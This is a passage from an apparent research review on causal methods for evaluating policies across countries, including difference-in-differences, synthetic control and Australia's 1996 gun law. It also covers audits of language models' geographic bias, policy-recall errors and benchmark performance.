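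"As much" can mean by the same percentage or by the same amount. If one country's rate goes from 20 to 10 while another's goes from 10 to 5, both have halved, so comparing percentages gives no effect, while comparing the raw numbers gives an effect of −5. Trends that are parallel on one scale usually aren't on the other, so an analyst should have a reason for choosing the scale. The choice of neighbor matters at least as much. On the California page, comparing the state only with Nevada gave an effect of −5.7 packs, far smaller than most of the other estimates.

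Nobody can observe whether trends would have stayed parallel without the policy, so researchers usually check whether they were parallel before it and are reassured if they were. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) gives several reasons for caution. Two countries can move together for years and then separate for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a new drug that reaches only one of them. The test may also be too weak to detect a difference in trends large enough to matter.

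A test for parallel trends before a law takes effect can be weak. Suppose the gap between two countries widens by 1 unit a year with or without the law, and random error in measuring a one-year change in the gap has a standard deviation of 1 unit. A test at the 5% level detects the widening in only about 17% of cases. In the other 83%, the researcher concludes that the trends look parallel and may then report the next year's widening as an effect of the law.

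Studies that pass a test for pre-trends can also be more biased than average, as Jonathan Roth showed in *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018). A widening gap often escapes detection because the gap was, by chance, unusually small in the last year before the law. That year is also the baseline for measuring what follows, so the later widening looks even bigger. If the errors in the example are independent from year to year, the average bias is 1 across all studies but about 1.15 among those that pass.

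The test is still worth doing, because a large difference in earlier trends is a good reason to distrust a comparison. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) proposes a more careful version, in which researchers set an acceptable level of divergence in advance and test whether the divergence in earlier trends stays below it. If it does, they assume that later divergence is no worse, and they widen the margin of error according to how much divergence they saw. Readers can debate this assumption, which replaces the claim that the trends were parallel.

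### Countries that adopt at different dates

Most policies spread gradually, which can cause the standard regression that researchers long used for difference-in-differences to give misleading results. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that its estimate is a weighted average of many two-group comparisons, including some that use earlier adopters as the comparison group for later ones. Suppose two countries would both have stayed at a rate of 10 without a policy that lowers the rate by 1 in its first year and by 3 in its second. If one country adopts it a year before the other, then in the year the second country adopts, the first country's rate falls from 9 to 7 while the second's falls from 10 to 9. Using the first country as the comparison group makes the policy appear to raise the second country's rate by 1, when it actually lowered it by 1.

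| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, adopts in year 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Country B, adopts in year 3 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Between years 1 and 2, the rate falls by 1 in A and doesn't change in B, which gives a correct effect of −1. Between years 2 and 3, B adopts the policy and its rate falls by 1, but the rate in A falls by 2 because the policy's effect there is still growing. Using A as the comparison therefore gives an estimated effect of +1 for B. The standard regression weights these two comparisons equally, so its estimate is zero, although the policy lowered the rate every time it was in force.

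The remedy is to compare each adopter only with countries that have not yet adopted the policy. Plotting effects by years since adoption doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the usual regression for such plots can also mix up effects that differ between adopters. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains how to interpret the regression in that case. A prose answer can also make the mistake of using an earlier adopter as the comparison. For example, "Country B's rate fell by less than its neighbor's after the reform" is misleading as evidence against the reform if the neighbor had adopted it a year earlier.

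### Synthetic control and German reunification

Sometimes no single country makes a good comparison. West Germany in 1990 was large, rich and open to trade, and no other country combined those traits in quite the same way. Abadie and colleagues therefore compared it with a weighted mix of other countries in their study of reunification.

They began with a donor pool of untreated countries, which could contribute to the comparison. Their rule was to keep countries whose economies worked in a similar way and had suffered no large shocks of their own during the study. That left 16 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They then chose characteristics that help predict income, such as trade, schooling and investment, and looked for the mix of donors that best matched West Germany on these before 1990. Each donor j gets a weight w_j that cannot be negative, and the weights must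 add up to one. The procedure picks the weights that minimize

Σ v_m × (West Germany's value on trait m − weighted average of the donors' values)²

where v_m is larger for traits that predict income better. The result was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. The other eleven countries got zero.

| Before reunification | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany | Average of the 16 countries |
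|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person ($) | 15,809 | 15,802 | 15,038 |
| Trade openness | 56.8 | 56.9 | 35.3 |
| Inflation (%) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Schooling | 55.5 | 55.2 | 44.4 |

Ordinary regression also weights the other countries, though researchers rarely calculate the weights. Here it would have given Greece a weight of −9% and Portugal −8%, so growth in Greece would have lowered the estimate of what West Germany would otherwise have earned. The ban on negative weights prevents this kind of extrapolation and lets readers see which countries the estimate depends on.

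For each year after 1990, the estimated effect is West Germany's income per person minus the weighted average for the five donor countries. Abadie and colleagues estimated that reunification lowered West German income by about $1,600 per person a year on average from 1990 to 2003. By 2003, income per person was about 12% higher in the synthetic West Germany than in the real one.

To see whether a gap like that could arise by chance, they ran placebo tests. When they pretended that reunification had happened in 1975, no comparable gap opened up afterward. They then treated each of the 16 donor countries as if it had reunified. For every country, they divided the typical mismatch after 1990 by the typical mismatch before, and West Germany had the highest ratio of the 17, at around 15. If reunification had no effect and every country was equally likely to rank first, West Germany would have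 a 1 in 17 chance of doing so, or about 6%. That is the smallest figure this test can give with 17 countries.

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025), in *Erratum*, acknowledged that they had mislabeled the study's income figures as 2002 dollars when they were in each year's prices. The 12% gap compares two incomes in the same year, so inflation doesn't affect it. The $1,600 average is harder to interpret because it combines dollars from different years. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025), in *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum*, redid the analysis in 1990 dollars and got almost the same five weights. West Germany still had the highest placebo ratio, but the ratio fell to roughly 4. In current prices, mismatches in the 1960s had looked tiny partly because nominal incomes were so low then.

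Francis (2025), the economist who found the error, also argued in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"* that the donor pool left out countries that did badly in the 1990s, which would make synthetic West Germany too rich. Finland and Sweden, which had severe recessions in those years, are missing. So is Ireland, whose economy boomed, and leaving it out would have the opposite effect. Excluding countries with large shocks is a reasonable rule, but applying it requires looking at what happened after 1990, which brings back some of the risk of handpicking cases that the method was meant to remove.

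Francis also tried 44 versions of inflation-adjusted income, each using a different year's prices as its reference. Only 8 gave an effect with a p-value below 0.10, which in a ranking of 17 countries means West Germany came first. The result also depends heavily on including the United States in the pool. Absorbing a much poorer country was plausibly expensive, but "reunification cost West Germany 12% of its income" is far more precise than the evidence allows.

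Some cases have no good synthetic control. A weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the donors, so if an adopter's death rate is 20 and no donor's is above 15, the match will be poor however the weights are chosen. Abadie (2021) advises against using the method when the fit before the policy is bad. Spillovers are another problem. Austria makes up 42% of synthetic West Germany and borders the real one. If reunification increased demand for Austrian exports, the comparison would overstate the cost to West Germany. If it slowed Austria's growth by raising interest rates across Europe, the comparison would understate that cost.

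Analysts can also reach opposite conclusions by making different but defensible choices. *Debate over effect of reduced prosecutions on urban homicides* (2023) describes a study that attributed about 70 extra homicides a year in Philadelphia to a prosecutor's lenient policies. Critics tried other reasonable versions of the data and the synthetic control, and quite a few showed homicides falling. Reporting how a result changes with different donors is therefore a good sign in a study, and an answer that cites the study should include that information.

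### Australia's 1996 firearms agreement

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, Australia's governments agreed to ban semi-automatic and pump-action rifles and shotguns, register every firearm and buy back the newly banned weapons. Owners handed in more than 700,000 guns, about a fifth of the country's total. People who want stricter gun laws in the United States often cite the results, but researchers using largely the same death records have disagreed about them for twenty years.

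Australia's firearm deaths fell 47%, from an average of 628 a year in 1979 to 1996 to 333 a year in 1997 to 2003, but they had been falling throughout the earlier period. The public health researchers who made the main early case for the law, in 2006, therefore did not rely on the averages. They fitted one trend to the years up to 1996 and another to the years after, much as in an interrupted time series, and found that the decline in firearm deaths had sped up from 3% a year to 6%. The change was statistically significant for suicides, which make up more than three quarters of the deaths. It was not significant for homicides, though the numbers were small.

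The researchers also looked at deaths without guns to see whether people had switched to other methods. Those deaths also fell after 1996, so the researchers concluded that people had not switched.

| Yearly trend | 1979–1996 | 1997–2003 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearm suicide | −3.0% | −7.4% | −4.4 |
| Other suicide | +2.3% | −4.1% | −6.4 |
| Firearm homicide | −3.0% | −7.5% | −4.5 |
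| Other homicide | +1.1% | −2.4% | −3.5 |

Gilmour and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide*, used deaths without guns differently, as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences study. They assumed that a gun law should not affect those deaths. The figures in the table allow a rough version of their argument. The trend in firearm suicides improved by 4.4 points, but the trend in other suicides improved by 6.4, so firearm suicides did 2 points worse than the comparison group. Firearm homicides did 1 point better than theirs. The suicide figures therefore support the law if the counterfactual is the earlier trend in firearm suicides, but count against it if the counterfactual is the change in other suicides.

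Gilmour and colleagues used a longer series and a proper statistical model, and concluded that the agreement had no observable additional effect on firearm suicide or homicide. The trend in firearm suicide among men was significantly less favorable after the law. Kaplan (2018), in *Why Australia's famed gun control laws probably wouldn't reduce shooting deaths*, reported that the findings barely changed when the researchers moved the law's start date to 1998 or used earlier years. The researchers also suggested other causes. Australia began a national youth suicide prevention program in 1995, which could have reduced suicides by any method, and had adopted broader gun control policies in 1991.

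The shape of the earlier trend also matters. Gilmour and colleagues dated the decline in gun suicides to the late 1980s. Suppose a rate is flat for nine years and then falls by 6% a year for the next nine. A single trend fitted to all eighteen years will show a fall of about 3% a year. If the rate keeps falling by 6% a year after that, its decline will seem to have doubled. The Australian figures are not that neat, but the 2006 comparison does have this weakness. *Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts* also found that the drop in suicide attempts with firearms began before the buyback.

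But that study also gives a reason to doubt the comparison group. Gun suicides fell mainly because fewer people attempted them, and the most plausible explanation was that guns had become harder to get. Deaths by hanging and car exhaust followed a different pattern. If different causes drove the two groups of deaths, the change in one is a poor guide to what would have happened to the other. Before 1996, firearm suicides were falling while other suicides were rising, so their trends were not parallel. Comparing changes in trend allows for this only if the difference between the two trends would have stayed the same without the law.

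Other methods have not settled the matter:

- Leigh and Neill compared Australian states and, as Linden and Yarnold (2018), in *The Australian Gun Buyback Program and Rate of Suicide by Firearm*, summarize it, found that the buyback cut firearm suicide by almost 80%.
- Baker and McPhedran, in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, forecast deaths from the earlier series and found that firearm suicide was the only category the law may have affected.
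- *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* searched for sudden changes without specifying a date in advance, and its results suggested no large effect on suicide or homicide. The 2006 researchers had written that anyone could guess the date of the law from the figures.
- A synthetic control built from 28 countries, described in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, showed a significant fall in homicide but not in suicide. That is the reverse of the 2006 pattern.

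One member of the 2006 team had belonged to the Coalition for Gun Control, and Baker and McPhedran had ties to firearm advocacy groups. These affiliations are a reason to check the researchers' analytical choices, and enough of the data is public for others to do so.

The law's stated purpose was to prevent mass shootings, and on those its supporters have a stronger case. Australia had 13 shootings with at least five deaths in the 18 years up to Port Arthur and none in the next ten and a half. At the old rate, there would have been between seven and eight in that later period, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 2,000 if such shootings occur independently. They may not, since publicity about one can inspire another. *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* adds that eleven of the 13 could have happened with guns that stayed legal, and counts four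 later mass shootings. Four in nearly thirty years is still well below the old rate.

An accurate short answer about Australia would therefore separate the kinds of gun death. Mass shootings became much rarer after 1996, and the law is a plausible reason. Firearm suicides and homicides also fell, but they were already falling, and researchers disagree about whether the law made them fall faster. This distinction matters when applying Australia's results to the United States, where, as Kaplan points out, 61% of gun deaths in 2015 were suicides and a tiny fraction were from mass shootings.

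## Audits of what models assume and recall about each country

An answer about Australia's gun law can go wrong before any causal reasoning starts, because the model first has to choose Australia as an example and recall what the law did. Researchers have audited both steps by asking several models a fixed set of questions and counting each kind of answer. Most of the questions are about a single place, so the results are only indirect evidence about comparisons between countries.

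### Questions that leave out the country

The answer to "What is the legal drinking age?" depends on the country. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) used questions like this in *Location Not Found* to find out which country's answer models give by default. Their test set, LocQA, has 44 questions in 12 languages. Annotators looked up the answer to each of the 44 questions for 49 pairings of a language with a country, such as French with Haiti, which gives 2,156 items.

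The researchers asked 32 models the questions without any instructions. In languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses on average. Some of these matches are coincidental. For example, Indonesia's drinking age is 21, as it is in the US. If models had answered for a random country where people speak the language, the US answer would have appeared 26% of the time. The study measures US bias as the difference, which is 24 percentage points on average. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3, an open-weight model, to 42 points for xAI's Grok 4.

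Some of these US answers are more harmful than others. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. For example, when asked in Korean about the international phone code, it gave +82 for Korea, but also +1 for the US and Canada and +81 for Japan. In 6.5% of responses, the model replaced the local answer with the US one. When asked in French about the signing of the constitution, for instance, it gave the date of the American Constitution. In another 8.7%, the model chose the US answer where it was valid in only some of the countries that share the language. For example, 911 is the emergency number in Mexico, but Spain uses 112.

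The measure also tends to score a model as more biased if it lists several countries, because it counts a response if the US answer appears anywhere in it, while the 26% baseline assumes one country per response. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, made models list more answers, and this increase correlated with the rise in US bias (0.95). A longer list may help someone compare countries, but it is less useful if it includes the US regardless of the question.

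The bias towards US answers was strongest on questions about state and country, such as parental leave, compulsory schooling and the drinking age. The US answer appeared in 40.6% of those responses, against an expected 10.3%. The gap was only 5 points on questions labeled "law", but this is poor evidence that models are neutral about law. That category has just three questions, about jaywalking, paid vacation and pepper spray, and two of them have yes-or-no answers, so the US answer would often match the local one anyway.

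Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared countries that share a language. In Spanish, models gave answers valid for the US, Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than their fair share, and answers valid for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. In French, France scored higher than Haiti, Congo and Mali. Countries with more speakers generally scored higher, but the effect was modest. On a scale where 1 is a fair share, a country with ten times as many speakers scored about 0.19 higher.

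The researchers repeated the test with prompts that removed the ambiguity by naming the country, such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Some answers were still American. Among models that got more than 70% of these prompts right, the more accurate ones had a larger share of US answers among their errors. They also made fewer errors in total, so they did not necessarily give more US answers.

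### Policy topics in English and Chinese

Most LocQA questions ask for a single fact. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, used topics closer to a policy debate. Their 60 prompts are short phrases, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and none names a country. They gave each prompt to seven models in English and Chinese under three sets of instructions, which produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's system each response described, without seeing which model had written it. A second person independently coded 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

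The table pools all seven models and shows results for two of the three sets of instructions. Results for the third, which asked for a direct and concise answer, were broadly similar to those with no added instruction.

| System described | English, no added instruction | Chinese, no added instruction | English, one answer only | Chinese, one answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6% | 1.0% | 74.5% | 2.4% |
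| China | 3.6% | 51.0% | 0.7% | 53.3% |
| Another single place | 1.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Several places | 46.2% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| No particular place | 25.5% | 35.5% | 8.3% | 42.9% |

When the instructions required a single answer, three quarters of English responses described the American system. Without that requirement, fewer than a quarter did, and almost half named several countries. Even without the requirement, about half of the Chinese responses described only China's system, which is a problem for Chinese speakers who live in Canada or Singapore.

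The language of the question mattered more than where the developer was based. Four of the models came from US developers and three from Chinese ones, and all seven leaned towards the US when asked in English and towards China when asked in Chinese. When limited to one answer in English, the Chinese developers' models described the American system more often (81%) than the US developers' models did (70%).

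The 46% of responses that named several places are the most interesting for cross-national comparison, because the models chose those places themselves. The annotator recorded that these responses named more than one place, but not which places. The prompts are also fragments that few people would type, and three of the seven models have only 8 or 9 billion parameters. A full question to a leading model might get a request for the user's location more often.

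### Rankings and lists of countries

*The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026), the largest audit, compared places with each other by analyzing 20.3 million ChatGPT queries about countries, states, cities and neighborhoods. According to the University of Oxford's announcement of the research, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), the questions ranged from "Where are people more beautiful?" to "Which country is safer?", and the answers systematically favored wealthier, Western regions. Euronews (2026) reported that the model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

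A model that favors rich Western countries on such questions might also favor them as policy examples, although a forced choice about beauty differs greatly from a request for evidence on sugar taxes, where a model can draw on published studies. The ranking may also be unstable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that preferences of this kind change with the context in which people deploy a model. It tested the Oxford claim of a fixed ranking by repeating the comparisons for 15 countries and six traits in five contexts, asking each question 20 times per context.

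*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a test of which countries a model picks, though it is now quite old. It made five open-ended requests to GPT-3.5 for lists of countries to consider, repeating each ten times. The lists favored richer, healthier countries. Those named had a median of 3.15 infant deaths per 1,000 live births, compared with 14 for those left out.

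These audits make it plausible that a model's policy examples will lean towards the United States and other large or rich countries. That would not necessarily make a policy look better than it is, because citing the biggest adopters, unlike handpicking successes, turns up big failures as readily as big successes. A lean towards large countries biases the conclusion only if the policy works differently in them, as a tax might if it needs a strong revenue service and the smaller adopters lack one. Rich countries also tend to have more published evaluations, which can be a good reason to cite them.

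None of the audits involved asking models for policy cases, so they don't show how large the lean is in practice. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by taking policies with a known list of adopters, asking models many times in several languages where each policy has been tried, and counting how often each adopter appears. They could then check whether adopters that had bad results appear less often than adopters of similar size and wealth that had good results. Only this comparison would distinguish handpicking from a habit of naming famous countries.

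### One state's number given for another

After a model has assumed a place, it still has to recall the policy there. Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people on low incomes, is useful for testing this because its income limits differ between states. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the limits for pregnancy, infants and parents in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., making 153 items. Each limit is a percentage of the federal poverty level, so Feng could check official tables to see whether a wrong answer matched another state's limit.

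Both models gave the correct pregnancy and infant limits in 48% to 68% of responses. Claude gave the correct limit for parents in 21% of responses, and GPT did in 28%. Feng asked every question twice, in separate conversations, and studied the errors that a model repeated exactly.

| What the repeated wrong answer matched | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The same state's limit in an earlier year | 22 | 16 |
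| A standard federal threshold | 8 | 6 |
| Another state's current limit | 10 | 25 |
| None of these | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 51 | 62 |

GPT gave another state's limit for 25 of the 153 items. For example, it answered a question about infants in New Mexico with New York's 405%, and one about pregnancy in Louisiana with a figure for Maryland. Claude did this for 10 items, and was more than twice as likely to repeat an outdated number for the right state. Outdated answers were most common for parents, because the percentage changes every year in states that set this limit in dollars.

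A wrong answer that matches another state's figure can also be an old figure for the right state. Claude gave 41% as the limit for parents in Oklahoma. That is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018, so the answer may have been an outdated Oklahoma figure, and Feng left it out of the count. Claude also gave 218% for an Indiana limit. Feng counted that answer because it matches Kentucky's limit and doesn't match any Indiana figure from 2018 to 2025.

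The same limit can also appear as two different numbers, such as 200% and 205% of the poverty level, because Medicaid rules disregard income equal to 5% of that level and only some tables add it to the limit. Feng counted the repeated substitutions in four ways, each ruling out more of the queried state's own numbers before attributing an answer to another state.

| Wrong answers that match another state, after ruling out | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
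|---|---|---|
| Only the correct answer | 37 | 47 |
| Also the state's other way of reporting the limit, and values from three editions of the tables | 16 | 32 |
| Also its values from every edition since 2018 (the main count) | 10 | 25 |
| Also every other number in the state's rows of the tables | 8 | 15 |

The loosest check counts 4.6 times as many substitutions as the strictest for Claude and 3.1 times as many for GPT. Its totals are 3.7 times the main count for Claude and 1.9 times for GPT. It overcounts because the 51 places share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so a wrong number often matches another state's by chance. For the same reason, even the strict counts don't prove that the model retrieved another state's rule.

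When a model gets a country's policy wrong, it can be hard to tell whether it recalled an outdated rule or confused the country with another. Suppose a model says that a country offers 14 weeks of maternity leave when the correct figure is 18. The country's previous law may have offered 14 weeks, and several other countries may offer 14 now. A newer source would correct an outdated figure, but fixing a mix-up requires checking that the source covers the right country. Anyone scoring a model's comparison needs each country's earlier rules to tell these errors apart.

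The figures also don't show that Claude confuses states less often than GPT. GPT gave the same answer twice for 93% of items and Claude for 77%, so Claude had fewer chances to repeat an error. At least one of the two answers gave another state's value for 34 items with GPT and 27 with Claude, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Feng tested both models closed-book and with very little reasoning. Claude ran at its lowest effort setting, GPT ran with reasoning off, and both had to return just a number. Current chatbots often reason more and search the web, so their users would probably see lower error rates. American states share one program, one language and many of the same terms, which may make them easier to confuse than Portugal and Switzerland. But training data probably covers Indiana's rules far more thoroughly than those of many small countries, so recall of national policies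 could be better or worse than recall of state ones.

### Laws in different countries

*Place Matters*, the test on Los Angeles, London and Sydney, does compare countries. The researchers took 100 legal problems, on matters such as rent deposits and custody, from Reddit posts where people asked for advice, and removed anything that tied them to one place. They put each problem to three models from late 2024, once for each city. The models also had to summarize the provision they cited, and two lawyers compared the summaries with the provision's text.

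| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Major error | 24% | 37% | 46% |

"Any error" includes minor ones, such as citing the wrong subsection in an otherwise accurate summary. Major errors matter far more to someone comparing policies, and the gap between cities is even wider for them. Models very rarely invented an entire law. They usually named a real one but described it wrongly or cited a provision that didn't exist.

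The researchers suggest that models know more about places that people write more about. Their best evidence comes from within Australia, where errors appeared in 39% of the summaries citing the national Fair Work Act and in all of those citing New South Wales's Residential Tenancies Act, a state law. But the cities also differ in how their laws are organized, and fewer laws may be easier to cite correctly. The answers for Los Angeles drew on 37 different laws, mostly a few large California codes, while those for London drew on 78.

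*Place Matters* also describes *WorldBench* (2024), an earlier study in which Moayeri and colleagues asked models the same factual questions, such as population size, about different countries. Models' answers were consistently less accurate for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa than for those in North America. If this holds for policies too, a model comparing twelve countries that adopted a policy will describe some much less accurately than others, and the user won't know which.

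Repeating a question can give some warning that an answer is wrong. *Place Matters* asked each question ten times and found that answers repeated more often in the same words were less likely to be wrong. In Feng's results, however, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always gave the same Medicaid figure twice and was often wrong, so this check can miss errors.

CrossLex, Yang and colleagues' test of Chinese, Californian and German law, suggests that models know much more than this when they can choose from a list. It covers 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labor law. On multiple-choice questions about one place at a time, GPT-5.6 scored 99.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100%. But GPT-5.6 scored 43.7% and Gemini 40.5% on the matching task mentioned earlier, in which a model must get all three places right.

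The scores for each jurisdiction help distinguish real confusion between countries from trouble with the task's format. GPT-5.6 was right about China in 47.6% of items, California in 46.6% and Germany in 50.7%. These figures are barely higher than its score for getting all three right, so it must rarely have got only one or two right, and must have got all three wrong in at least 42% of items. A model that merely swapped the Chinese and German rules would still be right about California. Since GPT-5.6 identifies these laws almost perfectly one at a time, failing on all three so often looks more like trouble with the format. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, made more scattered errors. It was right about California in 77.8% of items and China in 42.4%, which is more like what real confusion between countries would produce.

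In CrossLex, the models' citations were much weaker than their answers. Yang and colleagues scored the citations with a measure that penalizes both missing and unnecessary sources. On questions about a single place, the largest models scored between 46% and 68%, even though most of them chose the right outcome almost every time. A model may therefore describe a German law correctly but cite a section about something else.

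PolicyBench, the test in *PolicyLLM*, has about 21,000 questions on national policy in China and federal policy in the United States. The questions fall into three levels: recalling facts, understanding the ideas and interests behind a policy, and applying it to a situation. *PolicyLLM* tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025, which averaged 61.0% on Chinese policy and 62.4% on American policy. Although these averages are close, there were some differences between the levels.

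| Average score of the 11 models | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 51.0% | 54.1% |
| Understanding | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| Application | 73.9% | 69.7% |

Recall was the weakest level for both countries. Most recall questions concern dates and articles of policy documents, and a wrong date can ruin a before-and-after comparison even if the model describes the policy well. The higher scores on application suggest that models reason fairly well about a rule when the question gives them enough information. The comparison between countries is harder to interpret because the questions about China are in Chinese and those about the US are in English. QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 65.3% on China and 58.0% on the US, the reverse of the usual pattern.

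### What search changes

*PolicyLLM* also tested university students with and without the policy texts. Having the texts made the biggest difference on recall and very little on understanding. A model with web search is in a similar position to the students who had the texts, except that it has to find the right documents first.

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, contains 459 questions about SNAP, the US food assistance program, whose rules vary by state and sometimes by county. Policy experts checked the scoring criteria. Vals AI ran models with and without web search, and with and without the chance to ask the user follow-up questions, to test how much each helps. It published averages for 13 models in the original results and 12 in a revised version.

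| Average score | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, no search | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| One reply, with search | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| Conversation, no search | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Conversation, with search | 56.3% | 58.4% |

Search added between 4 and 7 points in every comparison. The gain from conversation without search differed much more between versions, at about 7 points in Vals AI's original results and 24.5 in the revised ones. Follow-up questions can bring out details that a search can't, such as the user's income and household size. A model can also ask where the user lives instead of defaulting to one country.

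Search did not help every model. In the revised results, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 34.7% to 32.1% when it could search but not ask questions. Kimi K2.6 searched the most, about 58 times per question when it could also hold a conversation, but scored only 56.6%. Experts who reviewed the results found that models struggled with local office procedures, which often don't appear on public websites, and with some recent rule changes. Comparisons of countries involve similar difficulties, such as determining how strictly police enforce a law or whether parliament has amended it since most articles about it appeared.

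Newer models do better. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the benchmark with 76.9%, using both search and conversation. The two models Feng tested, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 67.2% and 66.5% under the same conditions, but the benchmark's questions differ too much from Feng's Medicaid questions to show how much search would have improved Feng's results. Guarino's *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions* also reports strong improvement over time. It tested about 45 models, but on a single question about SNAP asset limits, which is weak evidence about the whole field.

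When a question covers several countries, retrieval also has to keep their sources separate. Yang and colleagues built a search tool that looked only in the laws of the relevant place, but it brought little improvement. They concluded that models must also connect each retrieved law with the right country's outcome. Extra training (fine-tuning) on CrossLex examples substantially improved small models' citations.

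These tests start from a question about a known place or program, so they measure whether search helps a model describe a policy correctly. In a cross-national comparison, the model usually also has to decide which countries to look up.

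## Tests that ask models to predict what a policy did

After recalling what each country's law says, a model still has to work out what effects the law had. Prediction tests isolate this step by having the model predict the direction of an effect that a published study has already measured. Economists call this direction the sign of the effect.

A model can correctly predict the sign of a policy's effect without comparing anything. It may remember the study, or it may expect subsidies to make people buy more of whatever governments subsidize. Sign prediction is therefore a good test of what a model expects before it sees evidence and how far one piece of evidence shifts its answer. It reveals little about how the model would argue from evidence about several countries, because the model answers in one word. The next two sections cover whether a model could design a sound study and whether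 it becomes less cautious when a user asks for advice.

### 10,490 findings from economics and finance

Lee and colleagues built EconCausal from working papers that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. They used GPT-5 mini to extract causes, outcomes and the signs of effects from each paper three times, and kept only findings that appeared in at least two of the three runs. They then used three other models to filter out the weaker findings, which left 10,490 from 2,595 papers. Each finding has one of four labels: positive, negative, no statistically significant effect, or mixed, which covers effects that differ between groups or between versions of the analysis.

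Three economists checked 206 findings and approved 86.6% of those that had passed the filter. The rest had some fault, though rarely in the sign.

The findings feed three tasks:

- In the first, the model reads a short description of a setting, a cause and an outcome, and predicts the sign. One of the 1,807 questions concerns a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession.
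- The second tests transfer. The model also sees the sign that a related study found in another setting. In the pair on insurance subsidies mentioned earlier, it learns how a higher subsidy affected take-up in Jiangxi, China, and predicts the effect in Massachusetts. There are 415 such pairs.
- The third repeats the second with a false sign for the first study. The model might read, for instance, that the subsidy in Jiangxi reduced take-up, which is untrue. Each pair appears with all three possible wrong labels, which makes 1,245 questions.

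In each pair, one paper had to cite the other, and a model had to judge their causes and outcomes comparable. The two papers can study the same country. For example, one pair contains two studies of how government spending affects output in the United States. The results therefore concern transfer between settings in general, including different periods in the same country.

### What a foreign finding does to the prediction

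The average score on the transfer task was 74.75%, only 4.63 percentage points higher than a program would score by always copying the first study's answer. That program would score 70.12%, because the two studies had the same sign in 291 of the 415 pairs. Five of the 19 models scored lower than the program would.

The signs differed in the other 124 pairs. To measure the first study's influence, Lee and colleagues also asked the same questions both without it and with a finding from an unrelated study in its place.

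| Average accuracy | No other finding shown | Unrelated finding shown | Related finding shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both studies have the same sign (291 pairs) | 83.32% | 79.42% | 87.74% |
| The signs differ (124 pairs) | 55.81% | 51.83% | 44.27% |

When the signs differed, showing the related finding lowered accuracy by 11.54 percentage points. The share of predictions that matched the first study's sign, which the models had just read, rose from 28% to 44%. Unrelated findings lowered accuracy by about 4 points in both rows, so extra text does some harm by itself, but it cannot explain why related findings helped in one row and hurt in the other.

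Some of the 11.54-point loss is unavoidable. By definition, the first study points the wrong way in all 124 of these pairs, so anyone who gives it weight will do worse on them. Yet giving it some weight is sensible, since 70% of all pairs agree. Overall accuracy is a fairer measure, and it barely changed, from 75.10% without the first study to 74.75% with it, because the models gained 4.42 points on the pairs that agreed and lost 11.54 on the rest. At those rates, a foreign finding would improve predictions on average only if effects had the same sign in more than about 72% of pairs. A relevant, correctly reported study from elsewhere therefore did not help the average model, which seems a more serious problem than the low score on the mismatches.

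Different labels also don't always mean different effects. One study found an increase and the other a decrease in only 50 of the 124 pairs. The loss from seeing the first study was larger for these pairs, at 17.26 points. The other 74 pairs involve a mixed or non-significant result. Suppose a policy has an effect of 2 in two countries, and the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, is 0.5 in a large study of one country and 2 in a small study of the other. If both studies estimate the effect as exactly 2, the first result is clearly significant and the second is not. EconCausal would count this as a mismatch even though the policy had the same effect in both countries.

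With false signs in the third task, average accuracy fell to 58.66%. In 48.82% of cases, changing only which false sign the model saw changed its prediction about the second setting. A user who says that drug deaths rose after Portugal's reform could therefore get a different forecast for their own country than a user who says they fell. The task gave no warning that the signs might be wrong, so it was reasonable for them to have some influence on the predictions.

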